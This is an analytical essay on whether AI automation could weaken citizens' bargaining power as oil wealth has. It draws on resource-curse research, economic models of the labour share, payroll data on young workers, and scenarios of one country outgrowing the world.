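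Some public goods, such as free speech and free assembly, make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, a leader who faces unrest and needs citizens' work has reason to allow more of these freedoms, while one whose revenue comes from oil or aid can restrict them without losing that revenue. In their statistical tests, governments facing a threat of revolution tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had such revenue, and to increase public goods and democratise if they did not.

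Researchers still dispute how much coalition size matters. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) recalculated the main results of the theory's founding book using what they considered the correct method, and the most important ones disappeared. They concluded that coalition size had seemed powerful partly because it is correlated with democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith avoided some of this difficulty by comparing districts within one country in *Tanzania’s Economic and Political Performance*. They found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while those with larger ones had better access to health care and more household electricity. If Clarke and Stone are right, democracy may protect people for reasons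 that have little to do with coalition size, but that protection would still depend on democracy surviving.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2006 that a rich minority accepts democracy because the poor majority might otherwise revolt. The rich can promise to share their wealth, but they could break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the poor can then set taxes themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this account leaves out rulers who buy off some of the poor and repress the rest. AI could make that tactic cheaper, and it would weaken the original threat, since a general strike achieves little when machines do the work.

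Fear of revolt can lead rulers to provide for people even where nobody can vote. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they have reason to fear an uprising. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 both received just over $8,000 per person in resource income. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance would make uprisings easier to prevent. Their point about surveillance is stronger, because Oman's improvement lasted almost four decades.

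### What oil has done to democracy

The comparison between AI and oil relies on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse governments or weaker economies than others. The evidence on whether resource wealth harms democracy is extensive and disputed.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted how democratic it was five years later. He studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and accounted for earlier score, average income, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. Oil had a clear negative effect on the score. Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points because of its oil.

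Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the intelligence curse, since farming employs more people than mining for the same value of exports. But it doesn't show that people's leverage as workers caused the difference. Farm exports also bring governments less money, because most of the income goes to private producers, and that alone could explain the result.

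Ross then looked for the mechanism. Governments that got more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and goods were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Taxation therefore seems to explain part of the effect, but the influence of taxes on democracy faded within two or three years. One reading of his results is that people in oil states get generous education and health care but have little political power. That would be much milder than the neglect Drago and Laine predict.

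Ross reported that the effect of oil in his main result was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that removes lasting differences between countries. Such differences might explain why oil and a lack of democracy go together. A history of weak government, for instance, might leave a country both undemocratic and reliant on oil because it had no other industries.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) pressed this criticism. Using data going back to 1800 and models that remove such lasting differences, they found no sign of a resource curse. They also followed 53 resource-reliant countries over time and classed 45 as either helped or unaffected by their resources, and the other eight as possibly harmed.

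Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries are of little use for measuring oil's effect. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing over $500 per person. Haber and Menaldo had inferred that oil did no harm because oil states became somewhat more democratic, but they hadn't compared those states with countries that lacked oil, which had democratized more.

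Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international oil companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, which gave rulers a large income of their own.

This explanation is plausible but still disputed. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Oil income probably helped many autocrats stay in power after the 1970s, but the Latin American cases are hard to reconcile with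 a general rule that oil hinders democracy.

### Norway and the limits of the comparison

Established democracies have generally coped well with oil. Ross saw no noticeable antidemocratic effect from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

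When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press. Its state fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed so well, and that building such institutions takes a long time. Their objection is strong for poor countries and dictatorships, but less persuasive for the rich democracies that already have independent courts and regular elections, although not all of these are as well run as Norway.

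A better reply is that Norway still needed its people. About 70% of government revenue came from sources other than oil, and even countries much more dependent on oil need people to teach children, treat patients and run ministries. AI might do these jobs too. Drago and Laine also note that AI, unlike oil, will not run out, so governments would have less reason to prepare for a time when they needed workers again. No oil state shows what happens when a government can manage without most of its people.

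Another difference from oil is that AI income, for now, goes mainly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. A government that still relies on taxes from wages loses revenue when a company replaces workers with AI, so it has a reason to protect jobs or tax the company more. If it taxed the company and shared out the proceeds, people could keep an income, but the government would need their work less. Norway's experience suggests that this can turn out well if voters have firm control of the government before the money arrives.

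## How income would be divided if machines did most of the work

If work brought in little, most people's income before taxes and benefits would depend on how much the economy produced and how much of its capital they owned. In a toy economy of ten people, everyone earns the same wage, but one person owns 70% of the capital and the other nine share the remaining 30% equally. Output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so each person earns 6 in wages. The nine also split 12 of the 40 that goes to capital, which brings each of them to about 7.3. The largest owner gets the other 28, for a total of 34.

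Then machines take over most of the work, and the labour share falls to 5%. The last two rows of the table show the same change in an economy where the nine own only 5% of the capital.

| Nine people's share of capital | Labour share | Output | Income of each of the nine | Income of the big owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 7.3 | 34 |
| 30% | 5% | 300 | 11.0 | 201 |
| 30% | 5% | 150 | 5.5 | 100.5 |
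| 5% | 60% | 100 | 6.2 | 44 |
| 5% | 5% | 300 | 3.1 | 272 |

If the nine own 30% of the capital and output triples, each of them ends up with 50% more income, although wages have fallen from 6 to 1.5. They break even if output doubles, and lose a quarter of their income if it rises by only half. If they own 5%, their income halves even when output triples, and output has to grow sixfold for them to break even. A person who owns nothing needs output to grow twelvefold, because labour's share of it has fallen from 60% to 5%. Whether most people gain or lose from that fall depends on how much output grows and how much of the capital they own.

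Share ownership in the United States looks more like the bottom of the table than the top. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, reports that the wealthiest 10% of Americans owned 93% of the public stock held by households in 2023. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Total wealth, which includes houses, is less concentrated.

### How machines change wages

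Suppose that lawyers spend half their time searching old cases and half arguing in court, and that software takes over the searching. The lawyers then have more time for court work, and competition among them pushes fees down. Economists call this the displacement effect. But lawsuits become cheaper, so clients bring more of them, which pushes fees up. This is the productivity effect. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the software's searches.

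In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason to doubt that new tasks would help workers for long. They accept that innovation creates new jobs but argue that these jobs only recombine basic abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what to ask for, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can already do all three, the new job may never need a person.

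The effect on wages also depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2. When σ stays the same at every level of capital, the labour share equals

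1 / (1 + *a* × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)).

Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* depends on technology. Everything after "1 +" is capital's income divided by labour's income, which is 0.67 when the labour share is 60%.

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so doubling the capital per worker halves that ratio and raises the labour share from 60% to 75%. Ordinary taxis work roughly like this. A firm with ten drivers and eleven cars earns almost nothing from the eleventh car, but will pay well for another driver. With σ at 2, the exponent is ½, and the same doubling lowers the labour share to 51%, while ten times as much capital lowers it to 32% and a hundred times as much to 13%. Self-driving taxis are closer to this case, because each additional car can earn fares on its own. When σ is 1, more capital leaves the labour share unchanged.

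Most estimates put σ below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital is not a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Some economists disagree. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* describes work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who attribute the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper machinery and other investment goods. Their explanation requires σ to be above one, because if σ were below one, cheaper machines would have raised the labour share.

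A low σ doesn't protect workers from automation, though, because automation also raises *a*. In Korinek and Suh's model, *a* is (Φ/(1 − Φ))^(1/σ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. They start with σ at 0.5, Φ at 0.608 and 4.6 units of capital per worker, which gives a labour share of 66%. If Φ rises to 0.82 and capital stays the same, the labour share drops to 18%. Output grows by 31%, but wages fall by 64%, even though nearly a fifth of tasks still require people. So many workers have crowded into those tasks that a worker is no longer scarcer than a machine. The capital stock would have to grow almost ninefold to bring the labour share back to 66%.

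### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages in this model depend on whether automation makes workers less scarce faster than new capital makes them scarcer. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the model.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They rise with output, by about 2% a year |
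| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, made in 2023, so the dates are only illustrative. In both AGI scenarios, wages end up at about 36% of their starting value, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. Nobody becomes poor in the model, because a single household receives all the wages and owns all the capital. Korinek and Suh's scenarios therefore describe what happens to wages, but not who could live without them. That depends on who owns the capital, as in the ten-person economy.

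Some of Korinek and Suh's additions to their model lead to better outcomes for workers. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise along with the return on capital. If people insist on human priests and judges, and there are enough such jobs, workers stay scarce. But when Korinek and Suh add a limited supply of minerals that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

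The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. Restrepo calls work that has to expand for the economy to grow, such as producing energy, "bottleneck" work. He calls work that may not have to expand, such as fine dining or the arts, "accessory" work. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside it, while people may keep some accessory work to themselves. No worker can earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps growing, and the labour share approaches zero.

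Yet Restrepo calculates that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose that 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI, where they could earn what 1% of workers earned before AGI. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy no such move can raise output, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much as they used to. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if AI uses up something finite that workers also need, and land and energy are obvious candidates.

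Restrepo's model differs from Korinek and Suh's mainly in its starting point. Restrepo's workers have no machines before AGI, so they can take everything they need into the zone. Korinek and Suh's workers already earn more because they have machines to work with. Once the owners of those machines can earn a better return from AI, workers must pay more to use them or do without. Most people today are in this second position, like a crane driver who would still need a crane to do the same work in Restrepo's zone.

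The labour share could also take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo estimates the computing capacity of the whole economy at 10²¹ calculations a second, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the world's computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to grow at least ten-thousandfold to match a few billion workers. If AI needed less computation than a brain to do the same job, it would match those workers sooner.

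How disruptive the change would be depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by what AI can do. If AI could already do most jobs but compute was scarce, Restrepo expects employers to automate gradually, without any fall in total wages. If compute was plentiful and employers were waiting for AI to master each job, wages for a job could drop suddenly once AI mastered it. People who happened to hold the last jobs to be automated would earn a large premium for a while. The shortage of chips in 2026 makes the gradual version a little more likely, but there are still many jobs AI can't do at any price.

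### Could the labour share fall to zero?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more capital also meant higher wages, but will be right once machines can replace workers. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. People invest in more machines only if the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year because better chips keep making the old ones obsolete. If savers also want 3% for waiting, they need a return of at least 33%. If the return falls below that as machines accumulate, capital stops growing and workers keep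 some share of income.

Labour would still have some value even if machines were perfect substitutes for people. Albrecht treats this as the one other case in which labour becomes worthless and its share of income falls to zero, but in Korinek and Suh's model, a person whom a machine can fully replace earns what the machine earns. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, labour still receives 18% of income. The share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing, so the outcome again depends on the return on machines.

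Korinek and Suh assume that machines which can do everything return 50% and lose 10% of their value each year. If they lost 30% instead, long-run growth in the model would fall from 18% to 8% a year, but capital would still grow forever and the labour share would still shrink towards zero. Nobody has measured the return on a machine that can do every job, so neither side can show whether it would stay high enough for capital to keep growing.

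The difference between a labour share of 5% and one of 30% matters most to people with little capital. In the ten-person economy, if the nine together own 5% of the capital and output triples, each of their incomes rises from 6.2 to 10.2 with a labour share of 30%, but falls to 3.1 with a labour share of 5%.

Albrecht also mentions that land could stop capital from growing, but that might not help workers much. When natural resources limit growth in Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to the lowest return that investors will accept. With their figures for depreciation and patience, wages settle at less than a third of the level they would reach with unlimited resources.

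### Who would own the machines

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that inequality would rise even if nobody's share of the capital changed. Income would move from labour, which is spread fairly evenly, to capital, which isn't, since a person has only one brain but can own any number of chips. They expect most of the income to go to the owners of compute and robots, because these would be scarcer than the software that runs on them. If they are right, the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips are better placed than a developer that rents them.

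The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for stocks. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

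Ownership could also become more concentrated over time, because wages, which have slowed the concentration of wealth, would make up a smaller share of income. Suppose that the big owner in the ten-person economy saves half of their income and the other nine save a tenth of theirs. While the labour share is 60%, the nine provide 28% of new savings, which almost maintains their 30% share of the capital. When the labour share is 5% and output has tripled, they provide only 9%, and their share of the capital shrinks much faster.

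Large investors may also earn higher returns, because they can buy into young companies that don't sell shares to the public. According to Trammell and Patel, privately held firms owned 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and own 19% today. AI could narrow this advantage by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small investors' savings.

This forecast assumes that the gains from AI go mostly to people who own AI companies or similar assets. Trammell and Patel note that railways enriched the people who traded the goods they carried more than the people who built or owned the railways. Heirs may also waste their fortunes, and a government could tax large fortunes or pay everyone a share. But the railways' customers had labor or goods to sell, and full automation would leave many people with neither.

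### What payrolls and national accounts show so far

The labour market of 2026 has not collapsed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Employment at these firms has risen by about 6% since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by about 4% in the group whose work was most exposed to language models.

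Young workers have done worse. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap is mostly due to employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. So far, the data fit Drago and Laine's prediction that firms would begin by hiring fewer juniors.

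AI may not have caused this gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap persists when they account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates or exclude technology firms, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, although the exposed ones had recovered their earlier position by November 2022. National surveys show a smaller gap, perhaps because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect.

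Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says the effects began in 2022. That is suspiciously early for generative AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year.

The labour share is harder still to interpret. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%, but Trammell and Patel report that it recently reached as much as 44% in American business outside farming. For the American economy as a whole, it is lower and has changed less. The labour share was falling long before generative AI. Karabarbounis discusses technology, higher markups, growing market concentration and globalisation as possible reasons. Grossman and Oberfield found in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) that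 existing studies together explain the decline "many times over". A further drop this year would therefore be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

Even perfect data on today's jobs would reveal little about full automation. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital per worker and σ at only 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, with the fall complete by the time machines can do 91%. Wage data from that economy would show gains until the fall began. Payroll data can show where employers start to manage without people and whether the effect spreads from young workers to experienced ones, but not how many tasks will remain, how fast capital will grow or who will own it.

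### Poorer, less equal or less powerful

People could become poorer, fall further behind the rich or lose influence, and each of these can happen without the others. Whether output triples or rises by only half, the big owner's income goes from 4.6 times to 18 times that of each of the nine people who own 30% of the capital. But those nine become richer than before if output triples, and poorer if it rises by only half.

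What workers can buy with their wages also depends on prices. Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, measure wages in goods, so their figures already allow for machines making things cheaper. But they use a single kind of output, so they leave out the possibility that a worker who could afford ten times as many gadgets might still struggle to pay the rent if land became scarce. Trammell and Patel don't predict mass poverty. Wages could be very high under what they call full automation, as long as income from capital grew even faster.

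Income figures don't measure loss of influence. At Korinek and Suh's starting point, output would fall to nothing if everybody stopped working, because machines can't do the remaining tasks. In Restrepo's automated economy, output would fall only by labour's share of it. If that share was 5%, a strike by the entire population would cost the owners of the machines one-twentieth of output. The nine people on 11.0 each would be better off than their parents but have almost nothing to bargain with at work.

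Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and that AI may give many more people this ability. They think a society could, with some imagination, use it to give everyone a say in writing laws and sharing resources. This would be an alarming basis for democracy, because the danger of widely available AI is that a few reckless people would have the same ability.

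## What happens to countries that do not build frontier AI

The ten people in the toy economy lived under one government that could have taxed the big owner and paid the other nine, but no government can do this for the whole world. Almost all frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China, and nearly four in five people live somewhere else. A country could therefore divide the gains and the control fairly among its own people and still leave out most of humanity. For example, an American law that gave every citizen a share of AI profits would pay nothing to Nigerians or Poles.

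### Where the chips and the developers are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Per person, the United States has roughly 75 times as much AI compute as those other countries. An earlier Epoch AI count of large AI chip clusters, from May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, so China's share is less certain than America's.

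Models come from few countries too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Frontier models are a narrower category, and the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train them, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database.

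Even China is far behind in hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A middle-sized country is unlikely to do better alone, which is one reason some people propose that several countries build frontier AI jointly.

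*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available through the cloud, so a hospital in Lagos can rent computing time in Iowa. Countries that don't build frontier AI can also attract data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) finds that a data centre's profitability depends more on how quickly it gets online than on energy prices or tax incentives. The host country gains some tax revenue and construction work, but a foreign company may still own the chips and choose who uses them.

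### The loss of the wage advantage

For half a century, the most successful way for a poor country to grow was to make simple goods with low-paid workers and sell them to richer countries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could close this route. In their model, rich countries combine capital *K* with labour *L*, part of which they import in the form of goods such as textiles. World output is

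*Y* = *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*),

where *α* is capital's share of income. Automation raises *α*. Korinek and Stiglitz choose units in which the new technique starts to pay when *K*/*L* is 1. Above that level firms adopt it, but a small step of automation lowers wages as long as *K*/*L* is below *e*^(1/(1 − *α*)), which is about 5.3 when *α* is 0.4.

Suppose *K*/*L* is 2 and *α* rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises 7%, but wages fall 11%, and so does the income of a country that has only labour to sell. If *K*/*L* were 10, labour would be so scarce relative to capital that wages would rise 5%. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles and imports food. If its people already live close to subsistence, a fall in what their work buys could leave them without enough to eat.

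The loss may not last, since new investment can raise wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs and investors keep accepting the same return, workers end up better off than before. But when land or minerals are also scarce, their owners can take the gains instead. In the extreme case where machines replace workers perfectly, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. A copper exporter would then benefit, but a country with few natural resources to export, such as Bangladesh, would gain little. Oil exporters might also lose if AI helped the world use less oil.

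Poor countries have little influence over which jobs firms decide to automate. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who observes that rich countries' limits on immigration keep wages for unskilled work high there, which makes it worthwhile to invent machines to do that work. Once such a machine exists, firms can use it anywhere at little extra cost, including in countries where millions of people are looking for unskilled work.

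Automation in rich countries may eliminate jobs in poorer ones, a loss that figures on AI's direct effect on each job do not cover. A seamstress in Dhaka, for example, may lose her job to a robot in Ohio even if a language model can do none of her work. Measured by direct effects alone, rich countries appear more exposed. BOOM's *IMF Flags AI as a New Driver of Global Inequality* reports that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), a reprint of a World Bank press release, puts the share of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and more than three times as high in rich ones.

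Low exposure also means smaller gains. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), the IMF working paper behind BOOM's figures, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. On this estimate, poorer countries fall further behind but do not necessarily become poorer, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz think absolute losses are possible.

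### Profits booked abroad and access that can end

Suppose that a Kenyan insurer replaces 100 clerks, who each earn $5,000 a year, with software from an American company that costs $100,000 a year. The insurer saves $400,000, the clerks lose $500,000, and $100,000 leaves Kenya every year. Kenya still gains if the clerks find other work that pays more than $1,000 each on average. But if the clerks had been working for a British insurer, the savings would go to Britain, and Kenya would break even only if the clerks found jobs at their full former pay. Automation of export work is therefore much more dangerous for a poor country than automation of work for domestic firms.

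Kenya may also be unable to tax the American company. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that multinational firms often pay lower tax rates than small local businesses, while taking customers from the domestic firms that do pay tax. They fear that the leading nations could become "superstar countries" that collect most of the profit from AI, because one firm can serve the whole world at almost no extra cost.

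A country that relies on a foreign model for its hospitals or tax office also gives the developer, and the developer's government, a way to put pressure on it. American export controls on AI chips show that governments are prepared to use this kind of dependence. Smugglers still get chips into China, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. A small country would have less money for smuggling and no domestic chip supplier like Huawei.

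Countries that build frontier AI also depend on some that do not. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore matter to the United States even without a frontier developer. Very few countries have anything comparable. The rest will mostly live with standards that rich countries and China write, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that those standards will reflect poorer countries' needs.

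### Could one country outgrow the rest?

No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP today, as 80,000 Hours notes. Suppose that a country with exactly a quarter uses AI to grow by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. After *t* years the ratio is

1/3 × 1.26^*t*.

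The country has 90% of world output after about 14 years, when the ratio reaches 9, and 99% after about 24 years, when it reaches 99. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates. The second row uses 18%, the eventual growth rate of output in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 | 24 |
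| 18% | 3% | 8 | 24 | 42 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 27 | 46 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 | 145 |

This can happen without anyone becoming poorer. In the first row, the rest of the world's output grows by about 50% in 14 years and doubles in 24. But by then the leader could lose all its foreign customers with little effect on its economy.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a stronger claim, in which the gap in growth rates opens by itself. At present a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly. With AGI and good robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with the equation

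*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

in which each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Take two economies of 25 and 20, with *k* at 0.002. The larger grows at 5% a year to begin with and the smaller at 4%. After 19 years they have reached 500 and 83, so a lead of a quarter has become a sixfold one. A year later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which only means that it must stop being true before then. Forethought admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

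Trade weakens the argument because, if growth depends on size, what counts is the size of a whole trading bloc. Countries with 75% of world output could trade with one another and outgrow a leader with 25%, so the leader would first need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. Britain is an awkward precedent, though, because Germany and the United States copied its methods and caught up. Forming a bloc is an easier way to reach a majority, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

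No country, including the AI leader, can make advanced chips alone. Forethought considers a scenario in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half, and it could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. It might also get its way by threatening to stop trading, or withdraw from trade gradually. This argument holds only if the leader can rebuild the missing industries before other countries find substitutes for what it used to sell them.

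The leading AI country might fail to outgrow the rest of the world because other countries could copy its technology, which is the objection Forethought finds most convincing. Followers can take apart a robot, train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, or hire its engineers. The leader's own companies would also help them. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German factories how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort that it may never make.

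In a comment on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human researchers would be left to talk or spy. That might protect a laboratory's secrets, but customers could still reverse-engineer its products.

The leading country would have trouble getting raw materials sooner than one would expect from the growth rates. A country that grows by 30% a year for 14 years produces about 40 times as much as before. Even if it needed only a tenth as much metal and energy for each unit of output, it would need four times as much of them as before. Foreign mine owners could raise their prices, and their countries would then grow by more than 3% a year. Forethought suggests that the leader might eventually turn to space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.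 It is unclear why other countries would let the leader take more than its share.

The leader's rivals might not wait that long. Forethought deliberately leaves out military action, and the forum comment assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a strict embargo. In the first row of the table, the leader would take five years to reach half of world output, and its rivals, some of them with nuclear weapons, could see during those years that they were being outgrown. The leader's partners would have reason to worry too. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the partners together.

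Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but doesn't rule it out. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double that capital nine times, to $512 trillion, before a rival caught up. At one doubling a month, that would take nine months. Forethought originally estimated that growth just after AGI would be closer to one doubling a year, but it now finds faster growth more plausible than it did then.

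In all these cases, the least believable assumption is that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3%. If it copies enough of the leader's technology to grow at 25%, the leader needs 84 years to reach 90%, and few technological leads have lasted nearly that long.

### What cheap models could do for poorer countries

Countries that never build a frontier model could still gain a lot from using one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries do not need giant general-purpose models if they adapt imported tools to local languages and institutions. B360's *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI or be left behind* (2026) reports that the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, recommends cheaper tools for health, education, justice and farming.

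AI will probably bring the largest benefits where trained people are scarcest. In a village without a doctor, an AI system may give a patient a first medical opinion, rather than the second opinion it would give a patient in Zurich. Korinek and Stiglitz see similar opportunities for farmers, who could get advice suited to their own soil and weather and sell without going through powerful middlemen. Tax collection could also improve. Governments have long struggled to tax taxi drivers, for example, but a ride-hailing platform records nearly everything a driver earns.

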